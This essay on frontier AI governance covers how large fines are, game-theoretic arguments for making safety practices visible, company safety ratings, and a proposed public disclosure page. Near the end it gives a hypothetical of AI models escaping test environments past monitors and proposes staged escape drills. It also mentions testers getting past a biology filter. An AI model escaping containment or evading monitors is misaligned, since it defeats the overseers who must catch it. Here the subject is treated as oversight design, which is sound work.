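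Requiring developers to have evaluators is most useful when a bad report has consequences. Rubio-Licht argues that a developer that fails an evaluation should have to fix the model or keep it off the market. The power to block a release would let a regulator enforce this, if the regulator were willing to use it against a popular company.

### What a fine is worth

The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company at that threshold takes in in under 18 hours.

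That comparison exaggerates the incentive to break the rules, because a company gains less than its full revenue by avoiding a delay. Its existing products keep selling while it waits, serving customers costs money, and some customers will buy the new model later. For a fairer estimate, suppose a new model would raise revenue by 20%, running costs would take up half of the increase, and the company would never recover the sales it lost during the delay. Skipping four weeks of required testing would then gain it about $3.8 million.

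Breaking the rule pays if this gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table assumes that the company cares only about money and that a court imposes the maximum fine. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the EU's €15 million is about $17.3 million, slightly more than 3% of the company's turnover.

| Maximum fine | Chance of paying | Expected fine | Does skipping the tests pay? |
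|---|---|---|---|
| New York, $1 million | 100% | $1 million | Yes |
| New York, $1 million | 25% | $0.25 million | Yes |
| EU, $17.3 million | 100% | $17.3 million | No |
| EU, $17.3 million | 25% | $4.3 million | No, but only just |
| EU, $17.3 million | 10% | $1.7 million | Yes |

The New York fine would not deter this company even if the state caught every violation. The European fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it were above about 22%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, New York's fine equals about ten minutes of sales. The European maximum rises to $1.5 billion, so the chance needed for deterrence stays roughly the same, at 26%.

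Lawmakers in both states considered much larger fines. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and California's maximum also started at $10 million. A $10 million fine would have deterred the smaller company if it had more than about a 38% chance of having to pay.

The incentives are probably stronger than a $1 million fine suggests. One bad launch could involve several violations, such as a skipped test and a false statement about it. A public finding that a company lied about safety could also drive away customers and staff, and help investors sue. If Anthropic's value fell 1% from the level at its share sale, shareholders would lose $15 billion, which is 15,000 times the fine.

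A company faces these consequences only if someone finds the violation. In February, Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise with an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But officials can't see a skipped test from outside, so detection depends heavily on auditors, evaluators and employees inside the company. The power to withdraw a model deters violations better than a modest fine, because a company that is caught loses the early launch it broke the rule to get.

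## Why outsiders should see the structure, and what they can see now

Fines don't deter violations that nobody would notice. Most people outside a frontier developer can read little beyond its safety framework, a report on each new model and occasional announcements. Publishing more has drawbacks, and bank supervision shows that oversight can be strict while almost entirely secret. The case for visibility therefore depends on what outsiders would do with the information.

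### What people could do with the information

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by several dozen researchers at companies, universities and think tanks, proposed that AI developers make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false, which outsiders can support or undermine with evidence. One of its sample claims, that a developer will follow the data protocols it has specified, is easy to test against records. Almost no evidence could disprove another, that the developer will act in line with society's interests.

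A precise public promise lets outsiders catch a company breaking it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaching its framework only because OpenAI had published it. People who can check a promise can also ask for a better one. Austin also objects on democratic grounds that executives and officials decide in private meetings how much danger everyone else will live with, although 86% of Americans in one poll supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Visibility gives people something specific to object to, even though it doesn't give them a vote.

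Customers and investors can also react. A hospital choosing between two models could ask which developer has overdue safety repairs, and an insurer could charge that developer more. Some evidence from other industries suggests that this kind of pressure works. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule made the larger ones mail their customers an annual report on water quality, and estimated that the rule cut those suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%. Households can't easily switch water supplier, so embarrassment and complaints probably caused much of the drop. AI customers can switch, but they have less reason to care because the worst harms would mostly fall on other people.

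Public commitments give employees something to cite when they object to a decision. If an engineer tells a manager "I'm uneasy about this launch," the manager can simply disagree. But if the engineer can say "we told the public we wouldn't do this," the argument becomes about whether the company will keep its word, and the manager knows that a journalist could read the same commitment.

Other companies can copy what works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a developer adopting the best published provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Some of the best provisions come from companies rarely in the news for their models. Nvidia, for example, promises regular safety drills, and Amazon describes its security in more detail than any of its rivals. Provisions are easy to copy, but a company can copy a promise to run drills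 without running them.

### When rivals can see each other's restraint

Brundage and colleagues also asked how a developer could know whether its competitors were following good practice. They worried that unverifiable claims would contribute to a race to the bottom. Whether visibility would stop the race depends on how much a company gains by rushing while its rival is careful.

The table shows one developer's payoffs when two developers each choose caution or speed. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

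| The company's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 0 |
| Speed, with a modest prize for winning | 3 | 2 |
| Speed, with a large prize for winning | 5 | 2 |

When the prize is modest and the rival is cautious with probability *p*, caution yields 4*p* on average, because it yields nothing against a fast rival. Speed yields an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

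If each company thinks there is a 50% chance the other will rush, caution has an expected value of 2 and speed 2.5. Both rush and get 2, although each would have preferred the 4 they would get if both were careful. Suppose an evaluator whom both trust inspects each company and reports that it is keeping to its safeguards. If each then thinks there is an 80% chance the other will be careful, caution has an expected value of 3.2 and speed 2.8, so both slow down without anyone threatening a fine.

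The same evaluator could make things worse by reporting that one company is rushing, since the other would then rush too. But secrecy does little to prevent this. Brundage and colleagues noted that in arms control, states that can't check on each other may assume the worst and build the weapon anyway.

With the large prize, speed is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* that caution is worth for every value of *p*. Even a company that is certain of its rival's caution gets 5 by taking advantage of it and 4 by matching it, so visibility alone does not make caution the better choice.

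A penalty can make caution the better choice. If rushing carries an expected fine of 1.5, the payoff from rushing falls to 3.5 against a cautious rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so caution is better once *p* is above one half. With an expected fine above 2, a company should be cautious whatever its rival does. With a fine between 1 and 2, it should be cautious only if it is confident enough that its rival will be too.

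The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Both made this conditional on well-funded rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, on the same verifiable terms. A company that means this is willing to be careful as long as its rivals are too, so it should be eager for them to inspect it.

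OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. It could provide the reassurance needed in the first version of the example. Austin doubts that it will be enough, because financial and political incentives push the companies to go faster. The companies have modelled it on the body that polices American stockbrokers, but the new one lacks the backing of a federal regulator.

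Each side may be right about different decisions, since visibility should work better for routine launches than for the decisions that worry people most. Delaying a routine launch by four weeks for more tests would do a leading developer little harm, and a serious accident at any company could lead to harsh rules for all of them, so the prize for rushing is probably modest. But a developer that believes it is months from an AI able to improve itself may see a prize far larger than 5.

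### What two sets of ratings found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, adapted them from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four parts. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the practice, and 100% means it describes the practice to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them.

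The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two criteria: a board committee that oversees risk decisions and an internal audit unit involved in AI.

| Company | Overall | Board committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 90% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 50% |
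| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because it states that its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit, though it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork. OpenAI scored 90% for its board committee, which fits what is known about the committee's powers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% because it gives final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee, but it came second to last overall.

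All twelve companies also scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. The agreements METR and Apollo Research have since reached would presumably earn a few points there.

Because the scores measure documents, Meta and Nvidia got 0% for internal audit even though both have internal auditors. Conversely, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. SaferAI acknowledges that it can't tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes well. It also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

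Companies' rankings depend on what each assessment counts. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Assessments also differ on whether companies have addressed accountability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found some provision for it in all twelve frameworks, but a single sentence can be enough to count as a provision. SaferAI's median score for risk governance was 20%.

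The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than the frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give every indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

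| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The governance grades cover a company's legal structure and its treatment of staff who raise concerns. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the better policies said little about how the company would investigate a report or check that the system worked, and several companies' behaviour didn't match what they had written. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

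The reviewers of the frameworks repeatedly commented on who makes the decisions. They wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't work out which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' agreement, and they found no defined decision-maker at xAI. They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

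The index isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI's results, because it uses SaferAI's indicators for the frameworks. It also depends on companies' official reports being true. That mattered for this edition, because by 3 June the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in were already under way inside OpenAI. None of this was public, and OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment.

Yet the institute did spot a related weakness at OpenAI, which had disclosed that outside testing of its models "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The index advised the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. No other company had disclosed as much about the order of testing and internal use. The ratings are therefore more useful for deciding what to ask a company next than for judging which company is safest.

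### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and research into social harms. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

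The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal a model. All sixteen published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, so market pressure alone is evidently enough to make companies disclose flattering information.

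Some of the high marks mean very little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that generate either. The low marks are just as ambiguous, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish proof that they had kept them. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the next set of pledges require each company to report after six months on what it did about each one. The signatories of the White House accord could do this in the spring of 2027.

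At or after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twenty companies made the more specific promise to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anyone could check this in an afternoon by looking for a framework on each company's website. Even so, the eight companies suffered no obvious consequence for breaking their promise.

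A company can also publish a framework and then change it without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers and checked whether each company's own account of a revision told readers what had changed. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found 392 changes to the companies' commitments. The accounts did not mention 30% of these changes, and for another 34% they named the general subject but not how the commitment had changed.

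Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The accounts left out or blurred 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For instance, Google DeepMind's definition of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The company later removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

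Anthropic's record here is both better and worse than its rivals'. It is the only developer to publish marked-up copies showing every edit, but it didn't publish one for its largest revision, which dropped the commitment to pause. When it explained that revision, it didn't mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu used versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, for the first round of coding and most of the checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed on whether an account described a change fully or only hinted at it, so the 64% total is less certain than the 30%. The bias towards announcing good news remained when different models did the coding, and appeared in seven of the eight revisions. It need not be deliberate, since people who write announcements naturally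 describe what they are proud of.

### Objections, and ways to meet them

Some information would help an attacker. If a company reports how testers got past its biology filter, users can immediately try the same method. Trade secrets need some protection too. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security would weaken it. But at least one company had published something on every security indicator in their study, so companies that disclosed less could probably disclose more without much danger.

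A company can publish a summary with a log of what it has cut. One entry might read: "We withheld two paragraphs on a way past the biology filter because users could repeat it. The outside evaluator has read them. We will review this decision on 1 June." Readers don't learn the method, but they know what kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen it. The review date matters because information can stop being sensitive, and companies are rarely quick to release old information that embarrasses them. METR's table of the evidence it couldn't discuss is a step in this direction.

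Lawyers raise a different worry, that plaintiffs can quote any admission a company makes. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive statements about safety. A company that describes its failures in detail gives its opponents more evidence to use against it than one that says only that it takes safety seriously. SaferAI replies that legal exposure is the kind of accountability frameworks are meant to create. That is right about broken promises but less convincing about voluntary candour, because honest companies will learn to be vague if they get sued and vague companies don't.

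Aviation offers a partial answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about why an aircraft crashed, and federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's report as evidence in damages suits, though they can still use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule could protect a developer's published analysis of an incident while leaving the developer fully liable for the incident itself. Requiring the same disclosures from every large developer would also help, because a company could no longer gain by staying silent.

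If publishing the full report would do real damage, the company could give it to a regulator and publish only the date, the contents page and a summary. This loses some of the benefit of publication, since a regulator may be slow, timid or short of experts. But journalists and legislators would know the report exists and could ask what the regulator did about it.

The most damaging objection is that companies build these structures for show, since an organisation chart takes almost no effort to draw. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments developers define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Ratings can make this worse, because a company with no internal audit of its AI work could raise its score next year by adding a paragraph about internal audit.

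Companies can fix this by publishing what the structure has done. A company can't easily make up a three-week launch delay by its board committee, because customers, staff and competitors would remember the original date. A record of overruled safety officers, failed audits and late repairs is less flattering than a chart of the structure but much more informative. Companies could still pad the record with trivial delays, so an outside evaluator should check a few entries at random. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to the framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California's law and the EU code call for explanations of changes but not for a complete list.

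Finally, many readers can't judge what they are shown. If they compare two developers by counting reported incidents, they can mistake the less safe one for the safer one. Suppose one company has 20 models escape from test environments and its monitors catch 90% of them, while another has 40 escapes and its monitors catch only 10%. The first reports 18 escapes and the second reports 4. The second company looks far safer, and the first has a reason to monitor less closely.

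Each company could publish the results of drills alongside its incident count. If it stages 50 escapes a year and reports how many its monitors caught, readers can tell whether a low count reflects good models or poor monitoring. An outside evaluator should design the drills, or the company will stage easy ones. Most people will rely on someone else to read the details, as they do with company accounts. That is enough if a few capable, sceptical readers have the technical version and are free to say what they find.

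### What a company would publish

A developer could put nearly all of this on one public page. The developer would post changes to the framework and the named executives on the day they take effect, and update the figures every quarter. Details of unreleased models would stay off the page until the models go on sale, and the developer would record the omission in the redaction log.

- The executive responsible for each stage from training to release, what that person can stop, and the dated earlier versions of the list.
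- The members of the board's safety committee, their financial ties to the company, who can remove them, and whether they can halt training as well as a launch.
- How often the committee met, and each delay it required, with the length and a one-sentence reason.
- How many times the chief executive overruled a safety officer, and in which subject area.
- Every version of the safety framework, with the edits marked and each material change listed as stronger or weaker.
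- What internal audit examined, how many serious problems it found, and how many repairs are overdue.
- Who the outside evaluators are, who pays them, what they asked to see and didn't get, and their reports.
- Incidents and near misses, how long each went unnoticed, and the share of staged escapes that the monitors caught.
- How many safety concerns staff raised, how long they waited for an answer, and how many concerns reached the board.
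- The redaction log, including who outside the company has read the missing parts.
- An address for anyone who thinks a statement on the page is false, and the company's replies to earlier challenges.
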